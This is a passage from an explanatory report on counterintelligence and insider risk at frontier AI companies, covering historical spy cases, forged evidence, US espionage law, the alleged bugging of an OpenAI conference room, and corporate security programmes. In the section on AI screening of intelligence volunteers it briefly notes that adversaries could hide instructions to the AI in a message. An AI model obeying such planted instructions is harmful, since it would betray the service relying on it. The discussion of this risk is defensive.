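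### How the FBI pursued the wrong man

Investigators can make the same kind of mistake without software. In the 1990s, after the arrest of Aldrich Ames, the FBI knew that Moscow still had a source in American intelligence. Convinced that the source worked at the CIA, it settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. He fitted the profile well. He had worked on an espionage case that somebody had betrayed to the Soviets, and he jogged in a park near his home in Virginia where the real spy had used dead drops. When agents secretly searched his house, they found a hand-marked map of his jogging route through the park and mistook it for a plan of the drops.

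The FBI also tested Kelley by sending a man with a foreign accent to his door, who warned him that he was about to be arrested and offered him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit the next day. He also passed a polygraph test. Both results should have counted in his favour, although a polygraph is weak evidence either way, but investigators took them as signs of an exceptionally disciplined spy. Once they reasoned like this, almost nothing Kelley did could have cleared him. The CIA suspended him for more than a year, and agents told members of his family that he was a spy.

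In 2000 the FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly $7 million, for part of the KGB's file on the spy. The material included a tape of the spy talking on the phone. Agents expected to hear Kelley, but some recognised Hanssen's voice. Fingerprints on a plastic bag the spy had used for a delivery were also Hanssen's.

In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during this search. That may have been the most damaging mistake. A profile that fits only one person in 1,000 still fits about 20 people in an agency of 20,000, and if the spy works somewhere else, all 20 are innocent. Better software would not have helped, because any program that ranked suspects using only the CIA's personnel files would have put a CIA officer at the top.

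### Fabricated sources and forged files

The tape that cleared Kelley would be less convincing today, because AI software can imitate a voice from a short sample. The fingerprints would still be strong evidence if the FBI could trust the person who supplied the bag.

Human sources invented reports long before AI, usually for money, asylum or attention. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence knew as Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The US government used his story to argue for the 2003 invasion, although the CIA had never interviewed him. He later admitted he had made up the story.

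A fabricator used to need some knowledge of the subject and enough patience to keep a story consistent. AI can now supply plausible technical detail and keep track of what the fabricator said six months ago. It also lets one person pose as many sources. Suppose a service receives 100 offers of information a year, of which 10 are genuine, and its checks accept 90% of the genuine offers and 10% of the false ones. It accepts nine of each, so half of its new sources are real. If AI raises the number of false offers from 90 to 990, the same checks accept 99 false offers, and only about 8% of the new sources are real.

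The best checks on a source depend on things that AI can't look up. An officer can ask about something the service knows but nobody has published, such as who sits next to whom in an office, or ask for a document or prediction that the service can verify later. How the source could have learned the information also matters, since a technician who describes a cabinet meeting must have heard about it from somebody. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first, so two people repeating the same rumour don't corroborate each other.

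Mulligan proposes letting an AI system handle the first contact with volunteers. It could answer at any hour in many languages, ask everyone careful questions and pass promising cases to a human officer. This would help a service cope with a flood of false offers.

But the risks are serious. A rival service could send hundreds of fake volunteers to learn which questions the system asks and which answers pass. Someone could also hide instructions to the AI in a message. Hackers would badly want the stored conversations, which would amount to a list of people willing to betray their governments. And a frightened volunteer may refuse to confide in a machine.

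Wrongly turning somebody away can be as harmful as accepting a fraud, and people make this mistake too. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, began approaching the CIA in Moscow in 1977, but the agency feared a trap and agreed to work with him only after several attempts. He became one of its most valuable sources of the Cold War. It would be safer to let the AI collect information and suggest priorities, and to have a person review anyone it recommends rejecting.

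Forged documents used to contain mistakes that gave them away. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency showed that letters about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fakes. One, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. A forger could now ask a language model to check the names and dates, so investigators have to rely less on whether a document looks right and more on where it came from.

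The origin of a file matters most when somebody may have planted it. Indian police arrested the activist Rona Wilson in 2018 and said letters on his laptop linked him to a violent plot. Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics firm working for the defence, reported in 2021 that an intruder had controlled the laptop for 22 months and put the letters in a hidden folder. It found no sign that anyone had opened them on the laptop, and found that they had been written in a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one installed there. Indian investigators dispute the findings. An intruder could use AI to write such letters in the victim's style, but that would not remove the traces of how they reached the laptop.

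Investigators should examine the original device whenever they can, and compare the file with backups, server logs and the software that supposedly created it. A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated, so it can't expose a file that was false from the start. Software that detects AI-made recordings can provide a lead, but it may fail on recordings from a newer generator. Guilty people can also benefit from the confusion by dismissing a genuine recording as a fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend".

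### Why suspected spies often face lesser charges

American espionage law in the strict sense protects information about national defence, which most secrets of an AI company are not. Prosecutors in a case about a company's technology are more likely to consider these four federal crimes:

| Crime | What prosecutors have to prove | Longest prison sentence per count |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting oral communications | The defendant deliberately used, or tried to use, a device to record a private conversation without the consent of anyone taking part | 5 years |
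| Theft of trade secrets | The defendant knowingly took or copied a trade secret, meaning to benefit someone other than its owner, and meaning or knowing that this would harm the owner | 10 years |
| Economic espionage | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, meaning or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or an organisation or person acting for one | 15 years |
| Acting as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general | The defendant agreed to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years |

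A trade secret has to be worth money because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. A company that lets every employee read its training methods may therefore have a weaker case in court, as well as being more exposed to spies. A separate law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign interests to register, and "unregistered foreign agent" can refer to either law.

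Files and camera footage can show that somebody took a secret, but the more serious crimes also require evidence of what the person intended and whom they meant to benefit. A judge threw out Ding's economic espionage convictions for lack of such evidence. Under the law, someone is a foreign country's agent only if they have agreed to act under its direction or control. Wanting to help the country, or having friends in its government, isn't enough.

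Sometimes the government has evidence of spying but doesn't want to use it in court, because a trial could expose how it was obtained, such as through a wiretap or a source inside a foreign service. The Classified Information Procedures Act lets judges approve summaries in place of secret documents, but only if the defendant can still mount a fair defence. If the government won't disclose something the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charge.

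Prosecutors may also have to act before an investigation is complete because the suspect is about to leave the country. Some accept a guilty plea to a lesser crime to avoid the risk of a trial. Candace Claiborne, a State Department employee, took money and gifts from Chinese intelligence officers and gave them internal documents. In 2019 she pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States by hiding these contacts, and a judge sentenced her to 40 months in prison.

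A lesser charge can also mean that the suspicion of spying was wrong. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these reasons applies, so they should not treat the charge as evidence of spying.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the case against him. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. Office cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

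It is not publicly clear why the staff looked behind the television. They may have been searching for bugs, fixing a fault or following up a tip. The discovery would reflect well on OpenAI's precautions if it came from a routine search, but not if it was luck. Nothing made public indicates that employee-monitoring software raised the first alert.

OpenAI or the FBI then seems to have chosen to watch for anyone who came back for the recorder. This made sense because the recorder alone did not identify its owner, and seeing who returned for it might. A photograph in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, taken from a charging document and dated 5 October, shows a man whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes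 hidden-camera footage of him allegedly checking the recorder. Some local reports say the 5 October footage shows him planting a recorder, but it can't show him planting the one that staff had found five days earlier.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. According to a Justice Department memo that ABC News describes, he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, when his parental leave was due to start. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversations in the room, where, according to the complaint, executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

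Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. They said these included dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which cites CNBC. If so, the recording must have begun well before 28 September, with this recorder or by some other means. At least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Prosecutors also found AI-generated transcripts, which they say Alfozan had sorted by date and content. The Jerusalem Post reports that he also allegedly used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build an encrypted recorder.

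The reported Saudi contacts are suggestive, but a job offer could also explain them. Prosecutors say that Alfozan often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he replied that he would wait until his shares vested. Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks" about such things as an apartment and a job for his wife. An engineer planning to emigrate might well write these things, but they are harder to reconcile with his lawyer's statement that he wanted to stay in America and was weeks from citizenship. That statement appears in 凤凰网's *美法官裁定OpenAI窃听案嫌犯阿尔福赞存在潜逃风险不得保释* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

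The Saudi government's help after his arrest is more unusual. According to prosecutors, a Saudi military official booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount. A government may do a lot for a well-connected citizen in trouble, so this help doesn't show that he had been working for it.

The strength of the public evidence varies from one claim to the next:

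| Claim | Public evidence | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody hid a recorder in the room | The recorder itself, which OpenAI staff found | Part of the interception case |
| Alfozan put it there | Camera footage, and prosecutors' account of files on his computer | He has pleaded not guilty |
| The recordings contain trade secrets | Prosecutors say that many "may" | No charge |
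| He was acting for Saudi Arabia | Messages, travel plans and the Saudi offers of help | No charge |

Alfozan faces a single count of intercepting oral communications. To prove it, prosecutors need to show that nobody in the conversations had agreed to the recording, which is probably why they stress that he recorded meetings he "had no authority to, and did not, attend". They don't need to identify a trade secret, a buyer or a motive. IANS reports that what he meant to do with the files is still under investigation. His intent would matter a great deal for a charge of stealing trade secrets.

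Officials have described the case in broader terms than the charge. When the Justice Department announced the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American technology "from foreign threats". The magistrate judge, Alex Tse, has been more careful. On 19 October he ordered Alfozan held without bail, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November he allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Alfozan has to pay half of the bond, and three old friends guarantee the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

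The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* was published before the hearing on the afternoon of 3 December, so it doesn't include the ruling. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

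## Running a programme inside a company and with government

A company that wants to find the next hidden recorder has to decide beforehand who searches the rooms, who is told about a discovery and who calls the FBI. Most of the programme is ordinary, but it is hard to decide how much freedom researchers should give up and how far the government should help or compel a private company.

### The parts of a programme

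The programme needs an owner with the authority to refuse a research director's request for access and to go directly to the board when a case concerns an executive. The owner needs help from lawyers, human resources and IT staff, because each sees only part of a case. The *Insider Risk Policy* (2026) of Trellix, an American security software firm, names one office as owner and sets up a working group. It sorts warning signs under seven headings, which include technical activity, finances and personal conduct but not nationality.

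Vetting starts with checking that applicants are who they claim to be. Constantin reports that before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic warned investors that people with false identities had tried to get jobs there and would keep trying. Further checks can depend on what each employee has access to. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests checking only immigration status and official watch lists for most employees. People who use unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and business ties. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance, with checks continuing while they held the job.

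California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, makes this harder. A company that buys an investigative report from an outside firm has to tell the applicant what the report covers, get written permission and offer a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. But candidates have a good reason to want a copy, since a mistaken report can end a career.

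Even perfect vetting would miss people whom a foreign service recruits later, so the company also has to limit what each person can access. Suppose everyone who can copy the weights has a 0.1% chance of becoming a source in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one becomes a source that year is about 63% with 1,000 people and about 5% with 50. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, found experts divided over how far to restrict access. Some wanted only a few tens of people to have it, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Software that lets researchers use a model without copying it would satisfy some experts in both groups.

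Companies also use physical barriers to limit who can overhear conversations. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Constantin takes these details from the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with the companies' plans.

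Sensitive rooms also need regular searches for recorders. If the searches always work, a recorder hidden at a random moment runs for an average of three or four days in a room searched weekly and about two weeks in one searched monthly. A phone in somebody's pocket can record just as well and leaves with its owner, so the most sensitive meetings also need a ban on devices.

Companies can give executives phones and laptops with nothing sensitive on them for foreign trips, which limits the damage if they leave one unattended. Directors can also ask executives once a year about relationships that a foreign intelligence service might exploit. Nvidia's directors apparently didn't ask Jensen Huang about this until recently.

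Employees need one number to call about a suspicious contact, and a separate way to raise concerns about the company itself. An employee who copies a document may be planning to show a regulator that a model is dangerous. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and a company that treats them as spies could break that law.

Monitoring needs written limits on what data the company collects, who may read it and when the company deletes it. A store of everyone's messages would also be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

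When employees leave, the company should close their access the same day, collect their devices and review many months of their file transfers. Google didn't close Linwei Ding's access until three days after he resigned. In California a company generally can't stop a departing researcher from joining a competitor, so it can only remind them which information is secret and sue if they use it.

Companies rarely publish what any of this costs. The table gives rough judgements.

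| Part of the programme | Money | Speed | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible owner | A few senior salaries | Hardly any delay | Little effect |
| Vetting | Small for most staff, large for a few | Days to months before somebody can start | Applicants disclose finances, travel and family ties |
| Access by need | Software and constant upkeep | Researchers wait for permission or repeat each other's work | Colleagues stop sharing results |
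| Separated rooms and buildings | Construction and guards | Meetings take longer to arrange | Chance conversations between teams stop |
| Searches for devices | Specialists and equipment | Little, if done at night | Little effect |
| Protecting executives | Staff, spare devices, secure travel | Trips need preparation | Executives give up some privacy |
| Reporting channel | About one analyst | A few minutes per report | Can improve it, if staff trust the channel |
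| Monitoring | Software, storage and analysts | Little for most staff | People write less candidly |
| Departure procedures | Low | Leavers may be idle in their last weeks | Colleagues may treat leavers as suspects |

A security programme's largest expense may be staff time that never appears in the security budget. If the rules take 15 minutes a day from each of 5,000 employees, the company loses 1,250 hours daily, the work of about 156 full-time staff.

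### Five levels of security

RAND defined its five security levels by the attackers each should probably stop, then listed the minimum measures for reaching them. The 2024 report covers only model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) added a parallel set for research ideas. The table shows some of the measures that affect people. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

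| Level | Whom it should stop | For the weights | Added for research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff | Nothing specific to people |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Regular training and drills | Informal sharing by need, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | An insider-threat programme, and staff who know that the company monitors use of the weights | Screening of new hires, behavioural analytics, spot checks, separate secrecy agreements for separate projects |
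| 4 | Most operations by leading states | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors | Limits on foreign travel, reports of relationships, compulsory holidays, searches on leaving secure rooms |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, protection for executives and key staff | Government-style clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

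Compulsory holidays exist because someone who hides misconduct by always doing a task personally may be found out when a colleague takes over.

RAND's level 3 covers a disgruntled employee acting alone. A source recruited, trained and paid by a leading intelligence service is a harder problem and belongs with level 4 or 5. A company could therefore reach level 3, have a working insider-threat programme and still be poorly prepared for the kind of human spying that worries the US government.

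Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden and compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. Higher levels would change what it is like to work at the company. Protecting ideas requires more intrusive rules than protecting weights, and those rules are hard to apply because researchers often have to combine ideas from several projects. RAND considered level 5 impossible in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach it that includes personnel security.

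All these lists rest on expert opinion, because nobody has compared the number of spies in companies at different security levels. The 2026 study had 20 workshop participants, three of whom specialised in human intelligence. The participants agreed that insiders were a primary risk and that dividing up information was essential. But some from cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed or shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought such rooms were essential against states. RAND's earlier experts disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

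### Where AI companies stand

Companies have been hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. Ma gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine in 2025, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000, so salaries for Anthropic's 33 hires would total roughly $7 million to $17 million a year.

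The figures show that companies now take the problem more seriously, but they don't measure how many people do the work. They count hires, so they don't account for existing staff or departures. Revelio's category may also be broad. Reuters' examples of current vacancies include a threat-intelligence engineer at Anthropic, a job that may have more to do with hackers than with human sources.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. IANS reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also issued advice this year, including to avoid strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars.

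*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier developers at roughly RAND's level 3, though neither it nor any public audit scores them measure by measure. Anthropic has adopted something close to two level-4 measures, allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave its network. But the essay also lists embarrassing lapses at Anthropic that spring. An unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of its limited release, and mistakes exposed the source code of Claude Code and early details of Mythos.

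RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so level 3 may be generous. But the essay came out before much of this year's hiring, so some gaps may have closed since.

### What the government offers

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, contains the main federal offer to companies. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These may include sharing intelligence about threats, staging mock attacks, helping to vet staff and protecting data centres. The section doesn't name the FBI, the agency companies would normally contact about a security concern.

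Government help with vetting could be especially useful, because a government can check an applicant's name against intelligence files that companies are not allowed to see. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation on access, which would also ease the problem with California's disclosure law. But a rejected applicant might never learn the reason or have a chance to correct a mistake.

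Companies can decline the help, but the memorandum gives them no enforceable right to receive it. It also doesn't require agencies to publish which companies have joined or what help they received.

The Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to fight technology theft. It had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to an IANS summary of New York Times reporting. Six people cited by the Times said the Trump administration later disbanded it. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, which does not contradict their account. Other prosecutors can bring the same kinds of cases, so how much was lost depends on whether the strike force's staff and expertise stayed together.

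On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The task force's stated purpose is to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. Model theft is a different problem from misuse, and it is too early to tell how much attention the task force will give to theft.

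Some companies have reason to be wary of any offer. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. Earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Nguyen and Horowitz both see trust as central to whether the memorandum works. A company in disputes like these may hesitate to hand over its personnel files.

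### What happens when protection is compulsory

Companies that handle classified information for the US government must hold a clearance for each site, run an insider-threat programme, and report suspicious contacts and security violations. DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees them, inspects their sites and can take the clearance away. These rules protect the government's classified information, so they don't cover an AI developer's own unclassified weights and training methods, even if the developer has a classified contract.

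*Industrial Security* (2026), an April report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how hard such a system is to run. DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year, with 479 people and $163 million. It oversees more than 12,500 sites, so at that pace each would get a review about every 32 months. Pentagon guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months. Officials said they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for each year a review is late.

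In 2023 DCSA told the Pentagon that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30% of the industry properly. Its preferred remedy included 436 more inspectors and field managers. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of the options DCSA proposed. DCSA gained 76 staff that year, but more than half went to headquarters, partly for another task.

GAO also found that one office, with 58 staff, oversees about 5,000 lower-risk sites, or 86 per person. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups of DCSA field staff criticised the office. Inspectors also struggle with a slow database that is often unavailable and can't show trends over time. The last part of its replacement isn't due until the 2028 fiscal year. GAO recommended better analytical tools for regional staff, a plan for the shortage of inspectors, a full assessment of the office overseeing lower-risk sites, and consultation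 with users about the new database. The Pentagon agreed to all four recommendations.

DCSA documented 815 violations that year. In most of them, the contractors themselves reported that classified information had ended up on an ordinary computer system. Finding such mistakes is useful, but very different from finding a source like William Bell, a defence contractor's employee who sold radar technology to Polish intelligence.

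### Voluntary help, binding rules or neither

Voluntary help can start without an act of Congress. A government agency may know that a recruiter is an intelligence officer long before any company could find out, and giving a warning takes little effort. Companies can also take the help they need and refuse anything that would slow their research for no good reason. Counterintelligence depends on people reporting things, and people tend to tell an adviser more than they tell an inspector.

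The main argument for binding rules is that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign service steals a model that is good at hacking, hospitals and power companies may suffer more than the developer. Competition makes this worse, because a company that restricts its researchers may fall behind one that doesn't. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that companies have powerful incentives to do little and that there is no sign the government will compel them to do more. A common minimum standard would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. It could also outlast an administration, which is one reason Nguyen wants Congress to turn parts of NSPM-11 into law. That proposal, however, covers weapons, testing and surveillance rather than staff.

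Companies can reasonably argue that they know their own secrets best and already have much to lose if a rival steals them. Official checklists age quickly in a field where the most valuable idea may be only a month old. RAND itself warns that rigid rules can distract a company from its own particular weaknesses. Governments lose secrets too. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, so sending the agency more personnel files isn't obviously safer.

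A few binding duties, such as naming an owner, reporting serious thefts and letting outsiders test security, look more workable for AI than the defence contractors' experience suggests, because only a small number of companies train frontier models. DCSA spends about $13,000 a year on each site it oversees, and the government could spend 100 times that on each frontier developer with little effect on its budget. The government would find it much harder to write good rules on whom to hire or how to divide up research, so voluntary help seems better there.

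### Suspicion by national origin

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated in another country. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China.

Treating such a large group as suspects is unfair and a poor way to find spies. Suppose 1,000 of the imaginary company's 5,000 employees were born in China, and both of the sources inside the company were among them. Suspecting everyone in the group would still be wrong about 998 of them. It would also draw attention away from people like Candace Claiborne, the State Department employee who took money from Chinese intelligence officers.

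The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Its successes included the conviction of Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who targeted GE Aviation. But in many cases prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs, not of passing on secrets.

MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and 148 defendants by late 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though this understates the success rate because many cases were unfinished and some defendants were out of reach in China.

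Several of the academic cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022, and in 2024 an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offences. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led the department's national security division, said a review had found no evidence of bias but acknowledged that the initiative's name and its grouping of cases had created a harmful impression of bias.

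Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the initiative's final months. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped distribute the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues also found that departures had risen since 2018, but the pandemic and better offers from China probably contributed.

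A study by Ruixue Jia and colleagues gives stronger evidence of cause because it has a comparison group. It covers American life scientists after the National Institutes of Health began a separate campaign in 2018 to investigate undisclosed foreign ties. The output of scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China fell relative to that of scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries.

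Simon (2026), writing for the Quincy Institute, calls excluding people by nationality "strategic self-harm" and favours open research with targeted protection for sensitive subjects. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly argues that a scientist denied a government research grant because of an affiliation still has the idea, and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere.

### What the law allows

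Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars most American employers from discriminating by national origin, race or sex. It makes an exception for jobs with official national-security requirements, but a company's own rules don't qualify. A separate immigration law bars employers from preferring US citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. That law doesn't give people on temporary work visas the same protection, but Title VII still covers them.

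Export rules complicate this, because showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in penalties after the Justice Department found that its export checks had required permanent residents to show a foreign passport.

Some security advice would raise other legal problems. IANS reports that companies had discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. Such a rule would probably discriminate illegally by sex and, in California, by marital status. Briefing everyone who travels would be legal and would also cover married executives.

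Just Security proposes screening people by their access and conduct rather than their national origin. Screening under some American arms-export rules already works this way. It covers regular travel to certain countries, business interests there and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a rule about birthplace, but apparently neutral questions will still pick out mostly Chinese-born staff, because a researcher with parents in Shanghai will phone them every week and travel there. The company should instead ask everyone with the same access whether anyone they have such ties with could put pressure on them.

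Even when screening raises no concerns about an employee who is a Chinese citizen, the law still requires a licence before the company can show them some controlled technology. The government's policy is to refuse licences for military technology. Just Security therefore recommends keeping these employees off a few tasks, such as testing whether a model can help design weapons, and not restricting the rest of their work.

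Monitoring can harm people of any origin. Daniel Ravid and colleagues pooled earlier studies of electronic performance monitoring in 2022 and found more stress among monitored employees and no evidence of better work. Employees may react similarly to security monitoring, although its purpose is different. Level 4's rules on relationships and travel go further, because they give an employer a say in people's lives outside work.

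American law gives employers wide freedom to monitor their own computers, especially if staff have agreed to it. New York requires written notice. California lets employees ask what personal data a company holds on them, with some exceptions. It also makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, so a company that bugged its own conference room to catch a spy could be prosecuted. European limits are tighter. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2017, in a case against Romania, that courts must consider whether an employer warned staff in advance and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

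### Judging a programme from outside

An investor, regulator or customer could learn most from tests. An outside team can hide harmless recorders in meeting rooms and measure how many the company finds, and how quickly. With the company's permission, the same team can send staff realistic approaches and count how many people report them. It can also copy a few marked files a day for months, as a patient insider might, to see whether anybody notices. The company shouldn't choose the tests, because it may choose easy ones.

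An outsider could also ask for ordinary records, such as how many people can copy the weights without a second person's approval, and how many hours people keep their access after leaving. The number of employees the company investigated and then cleared, and how long that took, gives an idea of the harm to innocent people. Comparing the national origins of the people it investigated with those of everyone who had the same access would show whether it investigates some groups disproportionately. Publishing all of this could help a spy, but an independent auditor could see the details and publish a summary.

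Other numbers are easy to misread. A rise in reported violations may mean security is getting worse or staff have become more honest. Hiring 33 people shows effort, but not whether they would notice a source.

A clean record is poor evidence that a programme works, though it is the most tempting measure, because a weak programme is slightly more likely to produce one than a good programme is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a source, and that a good programme would detect that source within a year 80% of the time and a weak one 5% of the time. The good programme will then report a year without spies 84% of the time, and the weak one 99% of the time. After such a year, the chance that there is a source is about 5% under the good programme and still about 19% under the weak one. An outsider who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which figure applies.
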